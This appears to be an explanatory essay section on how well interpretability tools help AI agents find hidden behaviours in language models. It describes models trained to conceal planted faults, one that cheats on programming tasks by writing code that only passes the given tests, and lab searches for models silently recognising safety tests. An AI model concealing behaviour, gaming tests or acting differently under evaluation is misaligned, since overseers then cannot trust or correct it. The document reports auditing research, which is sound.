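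The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, knew that each model had a hidden behaviour. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. This is a generous standard, because a developer with ten possible faults would still need to find out which was real. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 on each model.

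| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from the agent | About 35% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools had a helper model write many varied prompts and collected the answers, without using the tested model's activations. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training to conceal it. On the models with the stronger concealment training, the same tools lowered the success rate by about 4 points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group.

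They could still be very useful in one case, where a model argued against AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the tools with a helper model.

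Some tools produced accurate evidence in separate tests and still didn't improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes:

- The agent didn't use the tool enough. When it had to write its own prompts for raw text, it never used the tool in two-thirds of runs.
- Misleading output distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those.
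- It failed to turn evidence into the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

People had the same trouble in the experiments on saliency maps, where viewers could miss a fault even when the explanation contained the evidence. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest. An experienced developer might too, but the benchmark doesn't measure that.

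The developers' results for natural language autoencoders are more favourable. Their abstract, which the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) republished, reports that agents with the tool outperformed baselines when they investigated a deliberately misaligned model. This result is self-reported and covers one kind of planted fault.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect, because training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces in its activations that are unrelated to the current conversation and that an investigator can look for. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that had arisen without being planted.

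In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It usually claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. An AI investigator tried various edits to the code and found that the parameter names caused the mistake. The model made it in 26 of 30 answers with the original names, and in 1 of 30 when the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

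The researchers collected thousands of explanations like this and turned the experiments behind them into a prediction test. A second AI system, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. In some conditions, the predictor could consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

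None of the three tools helped. For Gemma, the researchers varied how often the predictor could use each tool and how much output it received. The change in the detection measure used by AxBench was always between −0.012 and +0.004, and never distinguishable from zero. Results were similar with predictors from two other companies and after a night of automatic tuning by Claude Fable 5.

This negative result is more credible because the researchers who reported it had good reason to get the tools to work. Three of the paper's four researchers had helped develop natural language autoencoders, and Karvonen was the first author of the paper on activation oracles.

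The tools' output did change the predictor's answers, but it sometimes corrected a prediction and sometimes made one wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. The output usually mentioned both the thing that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but hardly ever a causal link between them. For natural language autoencoders, the output explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the effective edits. A developer needs that link to choose a repair, because knowing that the model represents "maximum" and also gives the wrong range doesn't show that renaming the parameter will help.

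The test has important limits. The predictor could only read activations, whereas real developers can also change them and edit the prompt. Allowing the predictor to do either would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Some edits may also be impossible to predict, so nobody knows the highest possible score. Finally, the test only included behaviours whose causes could be revealed by editing the prompt, which leaves out many faults in the training data.

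A developer wouldn't need the tools for this kind of behaviour anyway. A complete investigation with edits cost about $2 in fees for the AI investigator, and its experiments show directly what changes the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but argue that the test matters as a stand-in for questions that experiments can't easily settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a safety test without mentioning it.

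### What laboratories report

Laboratories already use explanation tools to examine their models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 describe searches for unspoken awareness of being tested and for signs that a model was reasoning about how it would be graded. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

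These reports come from the developer itself, and the uses they describe help assess a model. An assessment can influence whether a company releases a model, but we can't tell whether it did unless the company also reports what it would have decided without the tool. Orgad and colleagues list Anthropic's 2025 analysis of Claude's activations as an example of well-validated practical work, which by their definition should mean that it changed a decision.

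Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it is not clear whether current explanation methods are suitable for the serious failures that ordinary testing handles badly. They also warn that a partial or incorrect understanding of a model can create false confidence.

One published case comes closer to a change in a model. A language model sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian, and a natural language autoencoder pointed to a fault in the fine-tuning data. Somebody had translated the prompts in some examples into English but left the answers in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues cite the paper that reported this as one of the few public cases where such tools suggested hypotheses for debugging. They describe the diagnosis but don't say whether anyone corrected the data and retrained the model.

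They also tested whether the tool had been necessary. They described the behaviour without its cause to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and asked each for its five best hypotheses, ten times. Opus 4.1 included the right cause in its first three hypotheses every time, and Opus 4.5 did so six times. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the cause, so the wording may have helped. Still, a developer could probably have reached the same hypothesis without looking inside the model. Searching the fine-tuning data for English prompts with answers in other languages would then have confirmed it.
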